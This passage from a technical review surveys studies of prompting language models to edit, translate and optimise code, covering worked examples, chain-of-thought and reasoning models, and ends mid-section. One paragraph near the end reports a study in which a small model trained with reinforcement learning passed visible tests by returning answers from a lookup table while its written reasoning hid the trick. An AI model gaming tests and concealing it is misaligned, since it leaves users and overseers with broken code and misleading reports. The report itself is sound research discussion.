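| Benchmark | Examples, optimised | Examples, correct | Chain-of-thought, optimised | Chain-of-thought, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COFFE, functions | 33.67% | 70.60% | 35.43% | 64.57% |
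| COFFE, whole files | 22.45% | 77.21% | 21.09% | 66.33% |
| EffiBench | 5.37% | 45.54% | 7.21% | 55.02% |

On both parts of COFFE, chain-of-thought broke more programs and optimised about as many. On EffiBench it did better on both measures, so it doesn't always reduce correctness. The comparison had no instruction-only prompt, so we can't tell from these figures whether either pattern helped. Peng and colleagues' own system finds the slow parts of a program, applies strategies taken from past optimisations, and tests and repairs the results. It optimised 45.48% of the COFFE functions with 98.74% correct, which again suggests that bold edits are fine as long as they are checked.

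*Effect of Abstractions and Prompting Strategies on LLM-Guided High-Performance Optimizations* (Klepl, Brabec and Kruliš, 2026) is the best recent test of prompts on a reasoning model. In it, GPT-5.1, set to high reasoning effort, optimised 26 numerical programs in C. Specific hints about memory use, arithmetic and parallel execution produced faster code than a bare request and had little effect on how often the code was valid. Having the model first write a plan in a separate step gave no clear benefit over the bare request and tended to produce slower code than using the hints directly. The hints also led GPT-5.1 to run code in parallel more often, which could account for much of the gain on a machine with 64 hardware threads. The best speedup was still rising after five attempts.

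*TRACE* (2026) found that examples can improve both the speed and correctness of translated code. With two examples of efficient translations, DeepSeek's chat model passed 94.4% of the tasks, up from 91.9%, and its efficiency scores rose too. An instruction to write efficient code, without examples, lowered its pass rate to 90.2%. All three models in the comparison passed more tasks with the examples.

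Current models need less help to produce a fast and correct edit. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?*, gave five models the same prompt for 120 C and C++ cases, with no feedback. The strongest model's edits were correct in 94.8% of responses and at least 5% faster in 83.3%. GPT-4 reached 8.49% with a bare instruction in 2023, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the newer benchmark counts smaller speedups and includes only cases with a known optimisation. On the newer benchmark's 20 cases from real scientific software, the success rate was 67.0%.

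Speeding up code in whole repositories is harder. In *SWE-Opt* (2026), when the prompt contained the relevant files, between 18.6% and 79.4% of patches were correct, depending on the model. For most of the correct patches, the researchers couldn't distinguish any change in speed from noise.

Timing noise may also affect some published gains. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared 66 techniques for improving generated code, using one model and the same number of calls. Only one technique clearly beat sampling several answers and picking the best, and chance alone would produce about one such result. In about half the cases, techniques meant to make code more efficient reduced the running time but not the number of instructions the processor executed. Either better memory use or timing noise can produce that result.

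## Why do worked examples change the output, and which ones help?

There are four main explanations for why a worked example changes a model's output. It may show the format and style of the answer, for instance that the model should return bare code. It may identify which task the user wants, out of the many the model can already do. It may give the model new information, such as a company's own way of handling errors. Or it may supply text to copy. One example can do all of these at once, but the explanations lead to different advice. If only format matters, any well-formatted example will do. If the model copies, the example has to resemble the right answer, and a misleadingly similar example can make the output worse.

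### Examples with wrong answers

Examples can improve a model's accuracy even when their answers are random. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a text contains hate speech. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same options, so a harmless sentence might be labelled "hate". If models learn a rule from examples, these wrong answers should lower accuracy, yet the drop was usually no more than five percentage points. In most cases the models still did better than with no examples.

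Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples. With most models, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Examples helped little or not at all when the prompt listed only texts or only labels instead of pairing them. The researchers concluded that the models had mostly learned these tasks in training, and that the examples helped them identify which task to do. If so, examples may not help with a task the model has never learned.

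Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that these averages hide large differences between datasets. On a hate speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, differed by about 80 points between prompts with only correct labels and prompts with only wrong ones. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. With two options, about half of random labels are correct by chance, so that slope implies a loss of about 15 points from random labels, well above what Min and colleagues found. The two teams used different datasets and scoring methods, which may explain part of the gap.

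Kim and colleagues also found that wrong labels lowered performance least on tasks where the models did poorly even with correct labels. A small drop can therefore mean that the model was already getting little from the examples.

Correct answers seem to matter more when the examples resemble the question. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), random labels clearly lowered accuracy on almost all datasets when a program chose the examples by similarity. This makes sense because the answer to a nearly identical question is good evidence about the answer to the new one.

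None of these experiments involved code. A comparable test would need code that is wrong for its input but still looks like a plausible answer, which Min and colleagues note is hard to construct. CodeEditorBench may include an accidental version of this test, since all 19 models improved on changed requirements despite an apparently mismatched example. That result fits the format and task-identification accounts better than the idea that the models learned a rule. So does Paul and colleagues' finding that examples stopped helping GPT-3.5 once the researchers stripped surplus text from its answers.

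### Changing the code inside the examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, varied both the source of the examples and the code inside them. They used four models from 2024 on two kinds of task: 362 self-contained LeetCode problems, and 1,427 functions that the model had to fill in within real Python projects. For each task, a program retrieved five items. For LeetCode, these were similar problems with their solutions, and for the projects they were other pieces of code from the same project. These are the pass rates of Qwen2.5-32B in Python:

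| Material in the prompt | LeetCode problems | Functions in projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 15.2% |
| Five random items | 53.6% | 16.8% |
| Five similar items | 52.5% | 36.8% |
| The correct solution | 98.6% | 78.8% |

None of the four models improved by a statistically significant amount when given similar solved problems. Their answers were also no closer to the retrieved solutions than answers written without them, so the models seem not to have copied or adapted the solutions.

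Code from the same project helped all four models, mainly because it contained facts they needed. In one case, the model had left out a prefix that the project requires in a returned string, and a retrieved unit test showed the full string. Retrieval methods based on embeddings, which represent text as vectors, found 52% to 67% of the target functions' unit tests, while keyword search found 2.4%. On a subset of 586 tasks, Li and colleagues added one unit test to the keyword-search prompt, along with the names of the functions and variables in the correct solution. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate rose from 19.6% to 27.7%. A programmer could easily include a test but wouldn't have those names before the solution was written.

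So the models could use new facts about a project but did not learn a new way to solve a problem. In the optimisation experiments, retrieved pairs of slow and fast programs made GPT-4 much better at speeding up code, but it probably knew most of those techniques already. The examples may have shown it which one to use.

Li and colleagues also damaged the code in the examples. For LeetCode, they put the correct solution in the prompt and presented it as the answer to a similar question. With the solution intact, Qwen2.5-7B passed 86.5% of the Python problems. Removing the indentation lowered this to 84.0%, but renaming the functions and variables to `function0`, `var0` and so on lowered it to 55.5%.

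That drop of 31 points overstates the importance of names in ordinary examples, because here the example was the answer and the model only had to recognise it. With retrieved project code, the same renaming lowered the four models' scores by 7 to 12 points. Misleading names were more harmful than meaningless ones. GPT-4o-mini passed 37.9% of the project tasks with the original code, 31.7% with variables named `var0` and so on, and 23.3% when the variables had common names unrelated to their purpose. It therefore helps to keep names descriptive when anonymising code for use as an example.

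### From a random example to a similar one

Bug-fixing results from 2023 help to separate the effect of format from the effect of relevance. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?*, gave three OpenAI models short pieces of faulty code with a written hint about the fix. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the developer's fix:

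| Examples in the prompt | Codex | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Two random | 9.70% | 9.15% | 4.60% |
| Four similar | 32.25% | 25.25% | 18.15% |

The scores without examples are a poor measure of the models' ability to fix bugs. ChatGPT's average BLEU score was only 2.3, even though faulty code already shares most of its tokens with the fixed version. ChatGPT must usually have returned something other than bare code, and two random examples corrected much of that.

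Similar examples may have produced the further gain by showing the model what to change, because similar code often needs a similar edit. Format explains this gain less well. The larger number of examples doesn't explain it, since Codex scored only 9.95% with four random ones.

*Retrieval-Based Prompt Selection for Code-Related Few-Shot Learning* (Nashid, Sintaha and Mesbah, 2023) describes CEDAR, a system that retrieves similar examples and puts as many as will fit into Codex's context window. With these examples, Codex's output exactly matched the reference for 76% of test assertions (the lines in a test that state what should be true) and 52% of fixes for JavaScript errors flagged by the code checker ESLint. Both figures were slightly higher than those of models fine-tuned for the task.

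For the JavaScript fixes, CEDAR searched only among examples of the same error type. In one published case, the faulty code and the example both have an unreachable `break` after a `return`. The example's edit deletes the `break`, and the same edit is the right fix for the faulty code.

Gao and colleagues found that BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, did at least as well as three neural retrieval methods on bug fixing. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, BM25 did worse than the neural methods on project code. One possible reason is that their search began with a task description in English, which shares fewer words with the relevant code. For an edit, the search can start from the code itself, which favours keyword search.

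### Fourteen techniques on ten tasks

Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, testing 14 techniques on ten software tasks with DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini. The techniques include retrieved examples, examples written by the model itself, several kinds of step-by-step instruction, personas and emotional appeals. For each task, they took a random sample of 378 to 391 items and spread ten wordings of each technique across it.

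These are the average scores across the four models for the tasks that produce code:

| Task | Metric | Plain prompt | Best technique | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test assertions | BLEU | 25.24 | Retrieved examples | 65.44 |
| Translation | CodeBLEU | 30.19 | Retrieved examples | 42.08 |
| Deliberately altered code for testing | BLEU | 67.98 | Retrieved examples | 69.93 |
| New code | CodeBLEU | 23.18 | Several answers, with the most consistent one chosen | 24.44 |
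| Bug fixing | CodeBLEU | 36.26 | Examples written by the model | 36.02 |

Retrieved examples scored highest for assertions and translation with all four models. The gains of 40 and 12 points are much too large to be explained by chance when picking the best of 14 techniques, but the gains of one or two points on other tasks could be.

On bug fixing, no technique had a higher average score than the plain prompt. Self-written examples scored highest with three of the models, but the plain prompt did with o3-mini. This seems to conflict with the large gains that Gao and colleagues found, since both teams used bug fixes from the same research group's GitHub collection. The choice of metric may explain part of the difference. On the longer pieces of code in the 2023 study, similar examples raised the rate of exact matches from 7.3% to 21.9%, but BLEU only rose from 87.0 to 88.1. BLEU measures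 resemblance, so a correct one-token fix barely changes the score. The newer models may also have needed less help, and their prompts don't appear to have included a written hint.

Santana Junior and colleagues also asked the models why the best technique had beaten the worst. The most common reasons were structured guidance (32%) and relevant examples (22%). This is weak evidence about causes, because the models saw only descriptions of the two techniques and a selection of cases in which the better one had won. It is also unclear which technique was worst, because two of the paper's tables list different ones for nine of the ten tasks.

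### How much of the gain is resemblance to the reference?

A retrieved example can raise a similarity score without making the code any better. The assertions come from a Java dataset called ATLAS, and a sample printed by Nashid and colleagues has this reference:

```java
org.junit.Assert.assertNotNull(logManager)
```

Most programmers would leave out `org.junit.Assert.`, and so would most models. BLEU compares runs of one to four tokens and penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. If each name and punctuation mark counts as a token, two possible answers get these scores:

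| Output | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `assertNotNull(logManager)` | Yes | 22 |
| `org.junit.Assert.assertNull(logManager)` | No | 66 |

Every run in the short answer matches, but the answer has four tokens and the reference has ten, so the penalty multiplies its score by e^(1 − 10/4), or 0.22. The long answer tests for the opposite condition. Its shares of matching runs are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and their geometric mean is 0.66.

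These scores are close to the averages of 25.24 and 65.44 in the comparison of 14 techniques only by coincidence. But if the comparison's sample has the same kind of references, a single example would be enough to reveal the prefix, and that could account for most of the 40-point gain. Santana Junior and colleagues did not run the assertions, so their results can't show how many more were correct. The same concern applies to translation, where a retrieved pair shows the reference's naming conventions and preferred library calls.

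Near-duplicates are another problem. *Improving Deep Assertion Generation via Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) includes a baseline on the ATLAS dataset that finds the most similar test in the training data and returns its assertion. Without a language model, it matches the reference exactly 36.3% of the time and scores 71.0 on CodeBLEU, compared with 31.4% and 63.6 for the neural model originally built for this dataset. Adding a retrieved assertion to a fine-tuned model's input raised exact matches from 58.7% to 64.1%.

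For that comparison, the researchers checked that no item appeared in both the training and test data. This removes exact duplicates but not tests from the same project. In the sample prompt from Nashid and colleagues, the example and the target both come from the jsoar project. Santana Junior and colleagues searched the full original dataset and excluded only the item they were asking about, so any near-duplicates could have appeared in the prompt.

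Retrieving examples from the same project can be fair, since a programmer adding a test to an existing project can also look at the tests already there. But the resulting score doesn't predict how well the method will work in a new project with few tests. Researchers could make this clearer by also testing with examples retrieved only from other projects, and by always reporting the score for returning the retrieved answer unchanged.

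How much retrieval helps also depends a lot on what the search can find. When Gao and colleagues had Codex summarise Java code, similar examples raised BLEU from 17.3 to 37.0 on one dataset but only from 19.6 to 22.4 on another. The first dataset may still have contained many close matches, even though they had removed duplicates from it.

People sometimes prefer output that resembles the reference less. Haider, Mostofa and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting and Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Automated Code Review Comment Generation*, gave GPT-3.5 five retrieved examples of review comments. GPT-3.5 scored 8.3 on BLEU, compared with 5.6 for a fine-tuned Code Llama, but eight developers rated Code Llama's comments as more relevant, more informative and clearer. GPT-3.5 also had an advantage on BLEU, because the researchers generated five comments each time and kept the one closest to the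 reference.

### Order, diversity and number

The order of examples had a large effect on GPT-3 in an early sentiment test, but a much smaller one on Codex in the study by Gao and colleagues. Codex matched 30.95% of the developers' fixes when the most similar bug fix came last, next to the code to be fixed, and 29.80% when it came first. Across all tasks and metrics, putting the most similar example last was the best of three orderings in 17 of 27 comparisons. It is a reasonable default because it takes no extra effort.

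The order of the examples matters more when they are a poor fit. On the longer bug fixes, reordering the same examples changed the exact-match rate by a standard deviation of about 1.2 points when the examples were chosen at random, and 0.4 points when they were chosen for similarity.

A diverse set of examples can help when the same examples have to serve every task. Gao and colleagues sorted the training data into four clusters and took one example from each. Compared with four random examples, this raised the exact-match rate from 7.3% to 9.0% on longer bug fixes and from 10.0% to 10.4% on shorter ones. It also made results more consistent, at least for code summaries, where the gap between the best and worst of three sets of examples shrank from about 2.5 BLEU points to 0.6. But choosing examples similar to each task helped far more.

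A few similar examples are usually enough. Gao and colleagues tried between 1 and 64, and four gave 95% to 98% of the best score, depending on the task. Codex's bug-fixing score peaked at 32 examples and dropped sharply at 64, when the prompt exceeded the model's length limit. The researchers had to shorten over 80% of the examples, which lost 44% of their characters.

Truncation can't explain the decline that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found in code translation, because all 625 examples fitted within their Gemini models' limits of at least a million tokens. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, BLEU and CodeBLEU kept rising slightly even as fewer translations compiled, so researchers relying on those metrics would have recommended the longest prompt.

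The translation examples were chosen at random, and Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues suggest that irrelevant ones distract the model. They expect relevant examples to reduce the problem but did not test this. Until someone does, it makes sense to start with a few examples similar to the task and add more only if test results improve.

### When the model repeats the wrong edit

The main danger of a similar example is that the model repeats the edit it shows when the new code needs a different one. Suppose the instruction is "Fix the bug in this function", and the prompt contains this example:

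```python
# Before
def is_full(seats, booked):
    return booked > seats

# After
def is_full(seats, booked):
    return booked >= seats
```

The function to be fixed looks almost the same:

```python
def has_room(seats, booked):
    return booked > seats
```

A model that repeats the edit will change `>` to `>=`:

```python
def has_room(seats, booked):
    return booked >= seats
```

The correct fix is a different operator:

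```python
def has_room(seats, booked):
    return booked < seats
```

The repeated edit makes the function worse. The faulty version gave the right answer when every seat was taken, but the edited version is wrong for every input. A search program would probably rank this example first, because it compares how the code looks without checking which edit the code needs.

Li and colleagues saw a related failure in real projects. When the retrieved code contained a function with the same name as the one the model had to write, models sometimes copied it, even though it belonged to another part of the project. Telling the model which module each piece of code came from raised Qwen2.5-32B's pass rate from 36.8% to 39.7%, though the module information also helped with other errors, such as calls that left out the module name.

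However, models can adapt an example instead of copying it. In the jsoar prompt, the example's assertion is `assertNull`, but Codex correctly wrote `assertNotNull` for the new test. Models also sometimes make too little use of an example. GPT-4o-mini failed 22% of the LeetCode problems in Python even with the correct solution in its prompt.

A programmer can reduce the risk by stating what the function should do. "Return True if at least one seat is free" would rule out the repeated edit in the example above. A second example that needs a different fix, or none, would also help. If the output still looks wrong, the programmer can run the prompt again without the example to check whether it caused the mistake.

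None of these studies measured how often models copy an example's edit when the code needs a different fix. Researchers could estimate this by testing a model on the same faulty function with either a similar-looking example that needs a different fix or an unrelated example. If the misleading edit appears more often with the similar example, the difference estimates how often the model copied it.

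## Does writing out steps before the edit help?

Writing out steps first helps a model most when it has to work out what existing code does, such as which value a function returns. The gains are smaller when it has to write code, and a bare "think step by step" instruction often lowers accuracy. Except where noted, the models below were not trained to reason at length or had that reasoning turned off.

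### How written steps change the code

A language model computes each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before choosing the token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model reads the result back as input and can build on it. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, cite theoretical work showing that this fundamentally extends what transformers, the design most language models use, can compute.

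Written steps also narrow the choice of code. Once the text says "round the division up", code that rounds down becomes unlikely. The probability of an edit is then a sum over all the steps the model might have written:

```
p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)
```

Here x is the prompt with the code to be edited, z is the written reasoning and y is the edit. Suppose a model makes a correct edit 60% of the time without steps. With a sound plan it succeeds 90% of the time, and with a bad plan 10%. If 80% of its plans are sound, its overall success rate is

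```
0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
```

If only half of the plans are sound, the rate is 0.50, which is worse than with no plan. With these numbers, writing out steps helps only if more than 62.5% of the plans are sound.

The following function counts the full pages needed for a list of items:

```python
def page_count(items, size):
    return items // size
```

A programmer asks the model to count a partly filled last page too. A correct plan might be:

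```
1. With 10 items and 4 per page, two pages are full and 2 items are left.
2. Left-over items need one more page. With none left, add nothing.
3. So round the division up.
```

The code that follows from it is `return (items + size - 1) // size`. An incorrect plan can start the same way:

```
1. With 10 items and 4 per page, two pages are full and 2 items are left.
2. Left-over items need one more page.
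3. So add one to the division.
```

This leads to `return items // size + 1`. With four items per page, the three versions return:

| Items | Original | After the correct plan | After the incorrect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second edit follows its plan exactly and gives the right answer for the 10 items the plan covers. The mistake is in the plan, which omits the case where no items are left over. The same thing happened in the repair experiments, where models tended to follow a bug analysis that gave the wrong cause.

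Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, describe the value of the steps C as the amount by which they reduce uncertainty about the correct code Y for a task X:

```
I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)
```

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The paper suggests that bad steps do harm by increasing it. But averaged over all the steps a model might write, seeing the steps can't increase entropy. The page example suggests a better explanation, that a bad plan makes the model more confident in the wrong code.

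### Steps written as loops and branches

Ordinary written steps are a list of sentences, which can leave it unclear where a loop ends. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, had models write the steps with explicit loops and branches, after a line stating the input and output. A second prompt then asked for the code and warned that the plan might contain errors. All prompts except the zero-shot one contained three examples. These are ChatGPT's pass@1 scores on three benchmarks of small functions to be written from a description:

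| Prompt | HumanEval (Python) | MBPP (Python) | MBCPP (C++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.73% | 37.07% | 47.53% |
| Examples | 52.47% | 40.00% | 52.58% |
| Examples with plain steps | 53.29% | 41.83% | 53.51% |
| Examples with structured steps | 60.64% | 46.98% | 57.06% |

Adding plain steps to the examples raised the HumanEval score by only 0.82 points. Structured steps raised it by another 7.35 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 13.79%.

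Some of that gain may come from the sampling settings. For the structured prompt, Li and colleagues sampled 20 varied plans per task, then generated the code at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. For the other prompts, they generated the code at temperature 0.8, which makes random errors more likely. A version with plain steps and the input-output line scored 55.67%. If it used the same two-stage procedure as the structured prompt, which seems likely, the loops and branches account for about five points of the gain, and the procedure and the input-output line account for the rest.

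More detail in the plan didn't help. The model scored 55.23% when it wrote pseudocode instead. With five attempts per task, the lead of structured steps over plain ones shrank to 1.8 points, so the structure mainly made the first attempt more reliable. Ten developers also rated the programs written from structured steps as more maintainable, which matters for editing, though none of these tasks involved existing code.

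Researchers have since proposed many variants. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) sorts them into prompts that ask for a plan and prompts that use the structure of code, for example by splitting the problem into modules.

### Who writes the plan

Jin and colleagues compared several kinds of steps on six Python benchmarks of new code. Adding only "Let's think step by step" raised the average score of the two weakest models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5, by about one point. It lowered the scores of three stronger Qwen models by 1.7 to 5.8 points. (The paper says that it hurt all of them, but its row of averages swaps the two figures for the weakest models.)

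Guided plans, which broke the task into parts, did much better, raising GPT-3.5's average from 45.7% to 55.2%. But GPT-5-Mini, a much stronger model, wrote those plans, so the gain includes whatever GPT-5-Mini had already worked out.

In a test across 12 programming languages, Jin and colleagues kept the plan template the same and changed the model that filled it in. GPT-5-Mini's plans raised scores by an average of 4.7 points over no plan, while plans from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters lowered them by 2.8. The weaker model's plans were also less than half as long, so they may have left out useful details as well as contained more mistakes.

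Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, took this further by pairing different planner and coder models, with thinking modes off. In the formula above, the planner supplies p(z | x) and the coder supplies p(y | x, z). The plans listed the data structures, control flow and edge cases but contained no code. With plans from Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-4B solved 37.71% of LiveCodeBench problems. Qwen3-32B, which is eight times the size of Qwen3-4B, solved 27.43% without a plan.

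So even a small model can turn a good plan into code, and the main difficulty on these contest problems is finding the plan. Editing existing code may be different, because the algorithm is often already there and the difficulty may lie in details that a short plan leaves out.

### Explaining code before translating it

Translation is a code edit for which researchers have tested written steps directly. Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explain-then-Translate*, asked GPT-3.5 to explain a Python program in words and then translate it into one of 18 other languages. They ran tests on 20 translations of each program. These are the average pass@1 scores across the 18 languages:

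| Before translating | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.5% | 71.8% |
| A few sentences | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Detailed explanation of each line | 67.6% | 72.1% |

Without examples, a short explanation added 5.6 points and helped in 16 of the 18 languages. The gain was largest for Scala, where the score rose from 63.7% to 74.7%. But four worked examples alone did better than an explanation alone, and combining the two added almost nothing. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may not be worth the trouble when a programmer can easily supply a few examples.

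One published case shows both how an explanation helps and how it can introduce a mistake. The Python function finds the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n:

```python
def largest_divisor(n):
    for i in reversed(range(n)):
        if n % i == 0:
            return i
```

When GPT-3.5 translated the Python function directly into R, the loop started at n instead of n − 1, so the function always returned n. When GPT-3.5 explained the code first, it wrote that the loop runs from n − 1 down to 1, and the translation that followed got this right. GPT-3.5 also wrote that the function returns 1 if no divisor is found, which isn't in the Python code, and added a line to the R version that does this. The R version still counted as correct, although for n = 1 it returns 1 while the Python function stops with a division by zero.

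Some of the benefit has nothing to do with what the explanation says. For four target languages, Tang and colleagues replaced each short explanation with one written for a different program:

| Explanation in the prompt | Average gain over direct translation |
|---|---|
| Of the right program | 7.9 points |
| Of a random program | 4.5 points |
| Of a similar program | 1.7 points |

More than half of the gain remained when the explanation described a random program. The extra text may have helped GPT-3.5 return its answer in the right form, as worked examples did in the repair experiments. Explanations of similar programs worked less well than explanations of random ones, probably because the model is less likely to detect that the explanation describes the wrong program.

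Tang and colleagues also report that explanations help with difficult programs and can hurt with easy ones. They counted a program as difficult if direct translation rarely got it right, then used that same score as the baseline for measuring the gain. Part of this pattern would appear by chance, since programs that scored low partly through bad luck will tend to score higher in any second set of translations. A new set of direct translations of the same programs would show how much of the gain comes from the explanations.

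### Explaining a first draft

An explanation can also come after a first attempt and before a revision. Programmers call this rubber duck debugging, because explaining code line by line to a toy duck often reveals the mistake. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used few-shot prompts to get models to do the same with their own code. The model writes a program, explains it, receives or writes feedback, and revises the program. This can repeat for up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took no more than three.

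On 560 translations from C++ to Python, the success rates were:

| Feedback for the revision | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 80.4% | 89.1% | 77.3% |
| Explanation, without running tests | 83.9% | 89.1% | 78.0% |
| Test results | 91.6% | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| Test results and explanation | 92.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

Test results helped far more than explanations. They raised GPT-4's score by 11.5 points, while an explanation without tests raised it by 0.7. Adding an explanation to the test results raised the score by at most another 1.6 points. The gain from tests is somewhat inflated, because the same ten tests were used both to guide the revisions and to score the final program.

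Without tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first answers. Explanations helped Codex more, including on database queries, where no tests were available. Its accuracy on the queries rose from 81.3% to 84.1%, and by about nine points on the hardest ones. Many of its query mistakes were small omissions, such as a missing condition, which are easier to notice when an explanation of the query is next to the original question. GPT-4 gained only 0.4 points on the same task.

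### Predicting what code returns

To make a safe edit, a model has to know what the current code does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGlance*, tested this by giving models a piece of code and an input and asking for the result. They compared a direct answer with two kinds of chain-of-thought prompt, one with two or three worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and one with only "Let's think step by step". These are the first-attempt scores of the Qwen2.5 models:

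| Model size | Self-contained code, direct | Self-contained code, examples with steps | Library code, direct | Library code, bare instruction | Library code, examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 21.5% | 46.1% | 37.5% | 29.8% | 37.9% |
| 7B | 46.2% | 56.2% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| 14B | 58.4% | 74.8% | 62.0% | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| 32B | 65.3% | 77.9% | 66.2% | 61.6% | 68.0% |

On the 800 self-contained functions, examples with steps raised accuracy by 24.6 points for the 3B model and 12.6 for the 32B model. These gains are much larger than those from plain steps in code writing. They also fit the mechanism, since the number of lines a program executes best predicted failure on these functions, while the number of branches hardly mattered.

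The library tasks use code that calls packages such as NumPy and Pandas. On them, the bare instruction lowered the 3B model's score by 7.7 points and the 32B model's by 4.6, and barely changed the other two models' scores. With three attempts, though, it raised the 32B model's score from 69.7% to 78.1%. The written reasoning seems to have made that model's answers more varied.

CodeGlance has no prompt with examples but without steps, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reasoning and how much from the examples. The gap between the two chain-of-thought prompts suggests the examples matter a lot. Both prompts asked for steps, but on library code, the step-by-step instruction alone lowered the 32B model's score, while adding examples raised it.

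Steps also can't supply facts the model lacks. On 50 tasks that used unfamiliar functions, step-by-step examples lowered the 32B model's first-attempt score from 64% to 61%, while documentation for those functions raised it to 71%. With so few tasks, the three-point drop could easily be due to chance.

### Why code may need less separate reasoning

Sprague and colleagues found a similar divide outside code. They collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. In their own experiments on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer.

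Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For mathematics problems, the model wrote a Python program as its plan. The model then either answered directly from the program or worked through it in steps, or an interpreter ran it. For many models and datasets, having the program accounted for little of the gain. Working through it helped more, and running it usually helped most. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought is a poor but universal substitute for a tool that does the calculation.

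This may explain why plain steps do so little for code writing. The model writes the program and a computer runs it, so the model can skip the part of the work where written steps help most. To predict a program's output, by contrast, the model has to work through the program itself. The self-debugging results fit this explanation too, since running the tests helped much more than having the model explain its code.

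Edits probably fall between these two cases. Renaming a variable requires no calculation, but finding an off-by-one error may require tracing a loop. If this account is right, asking for the values at each pass through the loop should help more than asking for a general plan. The small gains from step-by-step prompts in refactoring and the mixed results in optimisation are consistent with this account, although those prompts also differed in other ways.

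Code can also partly serve as written reasoning. A model that writes a function signature, a descriptive variable name or a comment then reads it back as input, much as it would read a plan. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that on HumanEval, models, some of them trained to reason at length, produced 85–88% of their reasoning tokens after settling on an answer, compared with 52–75% on a mathematics benchmark. The figure for code is high partly because much of the later text is routine implementation, so it doesn't mean that a model could leave out 85% of the output.

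### Do the steps match the edit?

A programmer can check an edit by reading the steps before accepting it, but only if the code follows them. Jin and colleagues examined 174 cases in which two related models had the same plan but only one succeeded. In 37 of them, the reasoning was sound but the code didn't carry it out correctly. One program used a function from Python's `math` module, as its plan required, but never imported the module. Smaller models made 32 of these 37 mistakes.

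Mismatches between reasoning and code are also common in models trained to reason. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 1,023 programs from o1, DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini reasoning model, along with the reasoning written for each. The tasks came from real projects and included adding features to existing code. When the reasoning was correct, 18.5% of the programs were still wrong, mostly because the model hadn't followed its own steps. Among the 210 programs that passed their tests, 11.9% came with faulty reasoning, so rejecting every edit with a flawed explanation would discard some code that passes its tests.

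In the programs that failed, Zhang and colleagues traced 53.6% of the flaws in the model's reasoning to the task itself, mainly unclear requirements and missing context. Asking for more steps won't fix these flaws, but a programmer can read the steps to see where the model had to guess and then add the missing requirement to the prompt.

Steps can also hide what the code does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, for passing tests it could see. The model often learned to return the expected answers from a lookup table instead of solving the problem. With ordinary training, its written reasoning tended to contain only generic remarks about debugging and didn't mention the table. Other training methods made the model reveal the trick more often, but didn't necessarily stop it from using the trick. Hidden tests exposed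 these programs, but a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have had no reason to suspect them.

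## Do models trained to reason still gain from these prompts?

A general request to think step by step does little for a reasoning model, because the model already writes out steps before it answers. Worked examples still help when they show the output format or contain facts the model needs, but two teams report that examples lower a reasoning model's accuracy.

### How reasoning became the default

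DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a first version called R1-Zero. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training makes its successful answers more likely. R1-Zero practised on problems that a program could check, such as mathematics with a single answer or code with tests. It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training compared each answer's reward with those of the whole group:

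```
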